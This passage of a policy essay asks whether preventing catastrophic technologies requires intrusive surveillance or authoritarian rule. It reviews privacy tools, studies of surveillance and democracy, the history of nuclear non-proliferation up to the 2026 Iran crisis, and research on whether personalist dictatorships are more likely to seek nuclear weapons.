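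In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that causing harm is generally easier than doing good, and that technology is giving small groups the power to make worthwhile life on the planet impossible. In their view, people care too little about strangers and the distant future because human moral instincts evolved in small communities, and democratic governments have the same faults because their voters do. Persson and Savulescu deny that there is a moral right to privacy and would accept more surveillance, but their main proposal is research into drugs or other biomedical treatments that might improve people's moral motivation.

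Bostrom estimated that even halving the apocalyptic residual would barely lower the risk, so such treatment would do little unless it reached nearly everyone and almost never failed. A voluntary programme would miss the people who most needed it, while a compulsory one would be more intrusive than any measure in the table. The officials running it would also have the same moral defects as everyone else.

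### Surveillance that the public can check

Some writers think surveillance can be both extensive and accountable. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the scientist and novelist David Brin imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the footage, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thought cameras were coming anyway and that the best protection was letting people watch the authorities in return.

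Mutual transparency would help against ordinary abuses such as police violence. But citizens can see what an official does without being able to stop it, and someone who films an unlawful arrest still needs a court. Mutual transparency is also poorly suited to dangerous technology. If everyone could watch the cameras in a virus laboratory, they could learn the methods the cameras were meant to contain. The authorities would have to exempt the most sensitive places, where outside scrutiny matters most.

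Researchers working on "structured transparency" try to control exactly what each person learns. Their favourite example is a dog trained to smell explosives, which can alert an officer to a bomb in a suitcase without revealing the owner's letters or medicines. Software might similarly search encrypted data for one kind of evidence and report nothing else.

A bomb-sniffing dog is useful because explosives smell different from clothes. In biology, harmful and harmless work look alike, so a detector would have to report many innocent laboratories, and much of the privacy would disappear. A government can also change what a detector looks for. Software that searches for plans to build a weapon could later be used to search for plans to hold a demonstration.

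One common privacy tool cannot do this job at all. Differential privacy limits how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. If the limit is ε, then changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. For a system that flags suspects, this means

P(flag | plotter) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(flag | innocent person)

Suppose the system flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. With ε set to 1, which gives fairly strong privacy, it could flag a real plotter at most 0.27 per cent of the time. To catch 99.9 per cent of plotters, ε would have to be at least 6.9, which would give individuals very little privacy. Because the method hides individuals, it works well for population statistics but not for finding a lone bomb-maker.

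Tamper-proof records are more promising. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) proposes logs that would let outsiders verify how officials had used an AI system without seeing the private data. The paper describes existing methods as brittle and acknowledges that its privacy tools cannot stop a government from making people install cameras. A log can show a judge that officials ran an illegal search, but it is of little use if the judge is afraid to rule against them.

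In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), the law professor Matthew Tokson suggests that American courts might let police search recorded video after someone reports a serious crime, but forbid AI systems from generating crime reports on their own. Civilian boards could decide which uses to allow. These rules are sensible for burglary and murder, but they would remove most of the benefit of surveillance against an easily made weapon of mass destruction, because preventive policing has to detect the preparations before there is a crime to report.

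### Whether surveillance erodes democracy

Many people assume that rights violations eventually produce a government that nobody can remove. The largest relevant dataset, from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals in facial-recognition technology made between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. The paper compares this trade with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots, to account for some countries buying more of everything.

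Mature democracies bought more surveillance technology in total, averaging 18.2 deals per country against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it relative to their other high-technology imports, especially from China, and especially in years of political unrest. These purchases coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions when mature democracies imported Chinese systems.

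The study gives fairly good evidence that unrest leads weak democracies and autocracies to buy surveillance technology, since their purchases did not start rising before the unrest did. It cannot show that the technology then damages democracy. A president who plans to weaken the courts may buy cameras as part of the same plan, in which case democracy would have declined without them. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) makes this point about the data. The good result for mature democracies is equally hard to interpret. Strong courts may have restrained the police, or the systems may have been used only for limited jobs such as guarding bridges. Thirteen years is also a short time to judge a power that is supposed to last indefinitely.

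Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) deal better with reverse causation by comparing neighbouring East German counties on either side of district borders, where the secret police had recruited different numbers of informers for administrative reasons. Counties with more informers had lower trust in other people and in institutions, even after reunification. This is strong evidence that intensive spying does lasting damage to civic life. But East Germany was already a dictatorship, so the study cannot show whether surveillance turns democracies into dictatorships.

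Surveillance does not reliably silence opposition. Olvera cites research suggesting that fewer people protest after public security agencies acquire AI surveillance software. Yet Carrozza and colleagues report that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as digital control has deepened. Both could be true if surveillance suppresses some protests while other grievances grow. Carrozza and colleagues think the greatest danger is in semi-democratic countries, which can now buy a system of control that China took decades to build.

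Established democracies have exceeded proper limits in many cases. Barez and colleagues list secret risk scoring of air travellers in the United States, face recognition at protests in London, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud whose workings were largely hidden from the people it assessed. They chose these cases because oversight had failed, so the list does not show how often oversight succeeds. Dutch citizens still had a way to end the abuse through the courts. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system.

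Past democracies may have survived intrusive powers partly because so many people had to agree to carry them out, and automation might weaken that protection. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, the soldiers did not fire on the unarmed people who blocked their way. Tokson points out that police robots would not hesitate in that situation, and that a small group could command them without persuading thousands of officers to cooperate. Replacing officials with software would also remove people who might leak documents to journalists.

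### Who bears the coercion

A government that is accountable to its own voters may still coerce people abroad. The invasion of Iraq is the clearest example, since only Americans could vote against the president who ordered it. Democracies' nuclear programmes have also harmed people who had little power to object. Secrecy around French nuclear tests in Polynesia made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radiation, according to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*.

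Most definitions of democracy do not require a country to respect the rights of people abroad. The definition that van Buuren adopts requires only that citizens control foreign policy. But she argues that control of nuclear weapons cannot be fully democratic within one state, because the people the weapons could kill have no say. The same reasoning applies to enforcing a worldwide ban. An elected parliament might approve an air strike on a foreign laboratory, and the strike might meet every test of democracy in the attacking country. The scientists inside would still have no warrant to contest, no court to appeal to and no way to undo the result.

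A treaty reduces this problem if countries join it freely and can challenge how others enforce it. But some governments that sign are dictatorships, whose citizens never agreed to the treaty. A ban on an easily made weapon would also have to cover countries that refused to sign, and people there could not remove the foreign government enforcing it, however democratic that government was at home.

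## Nuclear weapons as the longest test of non-proliferation

Governments have been trying to stop the independent development of nuclear weapons for eighty years. They have tried or seriously considered nearly every method now proposed for newer technologies, from international ownership to war. Ten countries have built the bomb anyway, but many experts in the early 1960s expected far more.

### A plan for international ownership

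The first and most ambitious plan came in March 1946 from an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting uranium from peaceful programmes into bombs, so it proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries would keep only the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. Inspectors would not need to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one would break the rules.

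The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. It also refused to give up its veto or accept an authority that it expected the West to dominate. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

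Nobody has tried international ownership since, so we do not know whether it would have worked. The negotiations failed because the country with the bomb would not disarm before the controls existed, and the country without it would not accept controls while its rival was armed.

### Secrecy and the *Progressive* case

The United States tried to keep its knowledge of nuclear weapons secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel unless the government had released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, whereas ordinary secrecy laws protect documents that an official has decided to classify. On a literal reading, a private citizen who had never seen a government document could break the law by working out such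 information and telling a friend. The Act allowed the death penalty for disclosure intended to harm the United States.

The act also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain built its own and tested it in 1952.

The government's main attempt to use the Atomic Energy Act against the press was *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When *The Progressive* prepared to print his article, the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought this case was different, because the Pentagon Papers were historical and because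 the Act specifically allowed such injunctions. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country build the weapon sooner, and wrote that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren's injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found reports containing similar secrets on the open shelves of the library at the government's Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur historian of nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

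A court in a democracy was therefore willing to block a private citizen's article before publication because of what it might do. Some of the government's evidence was secret, and the editors could not read it because they refused to accept security clearances and the restrictions that came with them. However, Warren explained his reasons in public, other newspapers criticised him, and the government gave up once the information was out.

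The article is not known to have helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. Knowledge had not been the main obstacle even to building the simpler atomic bomb for some time. Between 1964 and 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable, but they had no plutonium to build it with.

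### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

Secrecy had already failed to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb when China tested one in 1964. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, China's test surprised both superpowers and led them to cooperate on a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. To persuade other countries to give up the bomb, it offered them help with peaceful nuclear energy and committed the recognised nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. More than 190 countries have joined.

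For the first two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the material that governments had declared. This worked badly against a government that hid an entire programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had secretly been working on a bomb near sites they regularly visited. Some experts later concluded that Iraq had been less than a year from a test.

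The IAEA's board then decided that inspectors should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. An Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 130 countries have accepted it. Syria had not accepted it by 2007, when Israel bombed a reactor there that the agency had largely missed.

Suppliers also tightened their rules after a failure. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on a list of nuclear goods that members would sell only under safeguards. Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its nuclear weapons programme as ordinary industrial machinery, so in 1992 the group added dual-use goods, such as certain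 machine tools. Kemp's finding that most states could build a basic centrifuge without imports suggests that such lists are more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it.

### Nine countries instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, President Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted nine at the start of 2026, with about 12,187 warheads between them, as reported in Asia Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

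| Country | First test, or estimated first weapon | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Britain | 1952 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | Recognised nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | About 1967 | Never joined |
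| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | About 1979 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s, tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 |

Up to 1964, a new country tested a bomb about every five years. In the 62 years since, five more countries have built one, about one country every twelve years, and no new country has done so since 2006. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up.

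Kennedy's number is a weak benchmark because he was describing a danger he wanted to avoid. The intelligence estimates of the time were also too high. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) recounts that in 1957 American analysts listed ten leading candidates for nuclear weapons, including Canada, Japan and Sweden. They thought Sweden would probably produce its first weapons in about 1961. If the forecasters overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb, some of the apparent success of non-proliferation reflects their error. But that error can't account for all of it, because more than thirty states have at some point explored the option and most of them stopped long before they had a weapon.

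### What held the number down

Every other non-proliferation measure relied on the fact that nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Decades of practice in countries such as Canada and Japan show that a country can guard, license and inspect a limited number of nuclear sites and remain democratic. People feared that plutonium would create a police state because of plans to put much more of it into ordinary commerce.

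The conventional explanation is that security guarantees reduced the demand for nuclear weapons, because a country under American protection, such as West Germany or Japan, had less need for its own. Potter cites work by the political scientist Etel Solingen that casts doubt on this. She found that Japanese interest in nuclear weapons had little to do with how reliable the American guarantee seemed at the time. Superpower commitments to Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea did not lead those countries to give up the bomb, while Egypt and Libya gave up their programmes without any guarantee. Guarantees raise no great difficulty for democracy at home, since parliaments can debate and ratify an alliance, though they do commit voters to risking nuclear war on another country's behalf.

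The superpowers also pressured their own allies. In the mid-1970s, the United States threatened its military relationship with South Korea to make it drop a secret weapons programme. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) compares the system to a cartel. Both superpowers had learned that an ally with its own bomb is harder to manage, so they colluded to coerce countries that would not join the treaty or obey it. They could do this only because most countries complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. They colluded in 1977, for example, when the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Western governments applied pressure, and South Africa abandoned the site but still went on to build six bombs.

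If this theory is right, a democracy enforced non-proliferation with an authoritarian partner, whose cooperation it needed in about half the world. That cooperation has weakened. Russia and China helped negotiate with Iran and voted for sanctions on North Korea, but they now obstruct pressure on both, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. Russia has come to rely on Iranian and North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine.

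Washington has not pressed all proliferators equally. *The "Double Standard" of Nonproliferation* (Shymanska, 2018) compares countries that started weapons programmes from 1964 onwards and finds that Washington tended to excuse democratic proliferators, especially friendly ones, and to coerce autocratic ones. Israel and India fit this pattern. With so few cases, though, it is hard to separate the effect of democracy from that of friendship with the United States. Pakistan was under military rule in the 1980s, but Washington kept sending it aid because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Treating democracies more gently may be good strategy, but it makes non-proliferation look like a rule from which America's friends are exempt.

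The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that governments that depend heavily on American trade or aid are deterred from starting a nuclear programme, so sanctions are mostly imposed on governments that they cannot sway. Sanctions therefore have a worse reputation than they deserve, because countries under them, such as North Korea, often continue their programmes. Dual-use technology may also make it easier for a government to give way. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that leaders caught with a suspicious programme can insist that it was always peaceful and then close it without humiliation at home. On this account, the low distinguishability that makes cheating harder to detect also makes it easier to stop. Sanctions can meet most democratic tests in the country that imposes them, since legislators can pass them openly and repeal them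 later, but they can cause great hardship for people in the target country, who have no vote on them.

Sabotage and force are harder to reconcile with democratic control. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Voters could not judge the operation beforehand because it depended on secrecy, and neither government has formally admitted to it. Air strikes are visible, but a leader can order them before the public or the legislature can object.

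Air strikes have had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and better hidden programme, which inspectors uncovered a decade later.

### Whether the treaty itself made a difference

Most countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never tried to build a bomb. The treaty may be the reason, or countries that did not want a bomb may have been happy to sign.

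The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to separate these explanations, using data for 1970 to 2000. They first estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty, given its characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. Countries outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members, according to the CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

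Other results are less favourable. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own review of 13 quantitative studies found that six associated the treaty with less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Potter reports that Philipp Bleek found treaty members no less likely to start a weapons programme but less likely to finish it.

According to the CSIS analysis, statistics are unlikely ever to settle whether the treaty has an effect, because countries choose whether to join. An example with invented numbers shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and that each of these has a 10 per cent chance of pursuing one in a given year whether or not it has signed the treaty. The other 80 never pursue one. If 76 of the uninterested countries join but only 8 of the interested ones do, members will pursue a bomb at a rate of just under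 1 per cent a year and non-members at 7.5 per cent. The treaty would appear to reduce the rate by 87 per cent even though it had no effect.

Matching should correct this if the data show which countries want a bomb. Rivalries and wealth can be measured, but a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has every reason to look like one that does not. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though they could more easily have exaggerated its size.

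Case studies also leave the treaty's effect uncertain. Solingen found that most of the governments she studied had decided against the bomb before they ratified the treaty. Jacques Hymans thinks the treaty looks successful mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". But safeguards clearly gave other governments information that they later acted on, as in North Korea and Iran. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, mostly by making programmes easier to detect and stop, but nobody can measure well by how much.

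### The Khan network and North Korea

Pakistan built its enrichment programme from centrifuge plans that A. Q. Khan stole. From the 1980s, he also sold the technology to other countries, including Iran, North Korea and Libya. His suppliers included businesses in Europe, South Africa and Turkey. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and middlemen in Dubai shipped them. Libya also received designs for a warhead. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

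This was more a failure of controls on theft and transfer than of controls on independent development, and democracies were responsible for much of it. The former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so the agency could watch him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. A police state might have jailed him despite the faulty summons, but only if it had caught him before he went home to Pakistan in 1975.

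North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb. In 1992 inspectors took samples showing that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The United States considered bombing its reactor site in 1994, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The two countries instead agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

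The inspections detected the cheating fourteen years before the test. Other governments knew about it but had no acceptable way to stop it.

### Iran and the review conference of 2026

Iran has been the main test since 2002, when an opposition group revealed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually broke the limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Stephen N R recalls in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that the head of the IAEA had warned this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

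Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, but by the standard formula for separative work, material at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the enrichment effort it needs. A few hundred modern centrifuges could finish the enrichment for one bomb within weeks, in a building that would not stand out in satellite images. The need for a large plant therefore protects other countries only until someone has built up a stockpile of partly enriched uranium.

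On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. In a memorandum signed in June and meant to end the war, Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The memorandum left the future of enrichment for later talks. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

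The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended most inspections. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China, which both voted against, can veto any action (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and that the only site it had been able to visit recently was the Bushehr power plant (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The agency had also noticed regular traffic at the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran is thought to store its enriched uranium. There is no verified evidence that Iran has moved towards a bomb. But inspectors knew the size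 of the stockpile to within a kilogram before the attacks, and now nobody outside Iran knows where it is.

Democracy also limits the use of force. In November 2026 President Trump said he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". His party had just lost the midterm elections, a defeat Vice President Vance blamed on the war. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports both remarks and argues that likely opposition from both parties makes another escalation improbable. If bombing only delays a programme, a government that relies on it has to be willing to bomb repeatedly. Voters who pay more for fuel each time may not allow that, which is how democratic control is supposed to work.

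The war also dominated the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Treaty members normally hold these conferences every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus, the third such failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). He called the outcome disastrous. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the milder lesson that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since these also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022.

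The failure does not change any country's legal obligations, and no country left the treaty after the previous two failures. The different treatment of Iran and North Korea may be a more worrying precedent. Two nuclear-armed countries attacked Iran, which had stayed in the treaty and had no bomb, but no country has attacked North Korea since it left and built one. A government that fears the United States could reasonably conclude that leaving is safer, provided it can get through the dangerous years before its first test.

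### An unusual bottleneck

Non-proliferation has considerably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but preventing it indefinitely is a much higher standard. If new nuclear states kept appearing at the average rate since 1964, there would be about four more in the next fifty years, and the chance of none would be only about 2 per cent. Since 1990 North Korea has been the only newcomer, and at that rate the chance of none would be about 25 per cent, so another nuclear state would still be likely. These calculations are crude, because the rate depends on politics and could easily change.

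Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and the world has survived because each had a government that did not want to be destroyed in retaliation. If the technology had been catastrophic in anyone's hands, non-proliferation would have failed in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The methods that achieved this slow spread did not require authoritarian rule in the countries that used them, although dictatorships did much of the enforcing. They depended on the scarcity of weapons-usable material, a bottleneck that few other technologies have. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, and natural uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a bomb. Neither plutonium nor highly enriched uranium has much use outside reactors and weapons, so almost nobody needs to own any. The IAEA can cover most of the world by monitoring about 1,300 facilities and other locations, even though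 the basic design of the bomb has been public for decades.

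## Whether authoritarian states are better at prevention

Democracies helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but those weapons require a scarce material that could be guarded. When a dangerous technology requires nothing so scarce, a government without elections, independent courts or a free press may seem better able to prevent its spread.

To prevent a dangerous technology from being developed, an authoritarian government would need the power to stop its citizens from developing it and would also have to be willing not to develop it itself. The Soviet police could have closed any private laboratory in the country, and no private group there is known to have worked on an atomic bomb, but the Soviet state built one. If a technology would be catastrophic in anyone's hands, denying it to everyone else does little good when the government is developing it in secret.

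### Who seeks nuclear weapons

For a long time, most researchers thought that a country's form of government had little to do with whether it sought nuclear weapons. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that democracy had a negligible effect, and several other statistical studies had similar results. Openness makes it harder for generals and scientists to run a secret programme, but elected leaders may want a bomb because voters like the idea, as many have in France, India and Pakistan. Five of the ten countries that built nuclear weapons were democracies when they began: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India.

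*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) argued that the earlier studies made the wrong comparison by treating all dictatorships alike. The Soviet Communist Party removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but a personalist dictator has eliminated or bought off anyone who could remove him.

Such a dictator has unusual reasons to want a bomb. A competent army might stage a coup, so personalist dictators often keep theirs weak. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between his own senior officers. A nuclear programme adds military power but leaves it with scientists, who are poorly placed to stage a coup. A finished bomb also discourages foreign governments from trying to overthrow the dictator. Few people at home can object to the cost. North Korea kept spending heavily on its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

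To test this, Way and Weeks used data on countries from 1946 to 2009. For the years up to 1999, they measured personalism with eight questions, such as whether people needed the leader's favour to obtain high office and whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. For later years, they used another researcher's classification of regimes. They ran their tests with two lists of nuclear programmes, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke.

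| Result | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years in which all other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds that a personalist regime was pursuing them, relative to other regimes | 4.95 times | 6.11 times |
| Risk that it would start a programme, relative to other regimes | 2.49 to 3.04 times | 2.39 to 3.20 times |
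| Number of programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The odds in the table come from a model that allows for a country's land borders, military and industrial resources, and income. It leaves out countries whose economies are too small for a nuclear programme. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so multiplying the odds by 4.95 multiplies the probability by less. A 2 per cent chance, for example, would rise to about 9 per cent.

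Counting years can mislead, because a regime that tries and fails for decades contributes a new year of pursuit every time. On Singh and Way's list, Libya alone contributes 34. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated how likely a country was to *start* a programme in a given year if it had not yet done so. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, in which the risk for country *i* in year *t* is

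*h*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) × e<sup>*βx*</sup>

Here *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the baseline risk, *x* stands for the country's characteristics, and *β* stands for the effect of each. If *x* is 1 for personalist regimes and 0 for others, a personalist regime's risk is e<sup>*β*</sup> times that of other regimes.

The estimates fall by about half or more, and become much less certain, when the outcome is whether a state starts pursuing a bomb rather than whether it is pursuing one. The estimate of 2.49 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 6.7, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

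Personalist regimes, whose leaders face the fewest limits, had the worst record, while other kinds of autocracy did not differ significantly from democracies. The second result matters more for the case for authoritarian control. With so few programmes, the data cannot rule out a moderate difference in either direction, but they give no support to the idea that authoritarian governments are better at restraining themselves.

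### How much weight the numbers can bear

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014), the journal version of the working paper, kept the main conclusion and reported that it held up under several different tests. One of the best tests in the working paper left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, and the association between personalism and the pursuit of nuclear weapons remained strong each time.

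The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a nuclear weapons programme. Singh and Way list programmes for Egypt and Libya, but Jo and Gartzke list neither. Jo and Gartzke date Iraq's programme from 1973 to 2002, Singh and Way from 1982 to 1995. Singh and Way also record a twelve-year programme in Argentina, but the political scientist Jacques Hymans studied the country in detail and concluded that it never had a weapons project. Montgomery and Sagan complained in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that researchers rarely check their findings against other people's dates. Way and Weeks did check, and their result holds even on a list without Libya, which would seem to be one of their best examples.

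Classifying the regimes also involves judgement. Way and Weeks count Stalin and Mao as personalist dictators, which seems reasonable, but Barbara Geddes's standard typology treats both as leaders of single-party regimes. With only 15 or 17 starts to explain, moving one or two countries between categories can noticeably change the results.

Personalism may also be a proxy for leaders' experience as rebels. Fuhrmann (2015) describes research showing that leaders who once took part in a rebellion are especially likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Many personalist dictators came to power by force, so it is hard to tell whether their unchecked power or their earlier experience matters more. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the causes scholars had proposed and found that most explain past proliferation poorly and predict new cases even less well. Solingen,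 in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, largely agreed.

The statistics are therefore more useful for questioning claims of authoritarian restraint than for predicting what a particular dictator will do. Still, the motive they suggest is credible. According to the Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics*, two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost power and their lives, which gives other dictators a personal reason to want a bomb. Overthrowing a dictator to prevent proliferation may therefore encourage others to seek nuclear weapons.

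### Why many of these projects fail

Dictators who want a bomb often fail to get one. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects since 1942. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in an average of about seven years. Only three of the ten that started later have succeeded, in an average of about 17 years, even though the basic science was by then common knowledge. (That second average combines three very different projects. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, because Hymans counts North Korea's 2006 test as a failure.)

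Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, blames bad management. Engineers have to be able to tell their superiors that a machine does not work. Where a "big man" rules through personal favours, he can easily overrule the engineers, and flatterers get promoted. Leaders tend to interfere more when they want the bomb more.

Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its nuclear programme in the 1980s and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Its scientists had begun with enthusiasm after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, but the leadership's distrust and bullying demoralised them. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, the regime made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields. Hymans therefore rejects the view that Iraq was within a year of a nuclear test.

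China did much better under Mao because General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, protected the experts from politics. China tested its bomb in 1964, nine years after the project began and only two years before the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities sent many scientists to work on farms. Stalin's project also gave its scientists a good deal of control over their own work, so a dictatorship can build a bomb if it protects its experts from political interference.

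Hymans answers the objection that the later projects mostly belonged to poorer countries with less industry by arguing that the countries that failed were on average considerably richer than those that succeeded. But the most industrially capable countries had mostly built a bomb or decided against one by 1970, so the countries still trying after that may have been weaker in ways that income does not measure.

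A dictator's bad management is useful protection against projects that need thousands of people to cooperate for years. It would offer much less protection against a technology that a small team could develop, since the dictator would only need to find a few competent people and leave them alone. Bad management may also weaken prevention, because inspectors, like engineers, have to be able to bring the leader bad news.

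### The Soviet biological weapons programme

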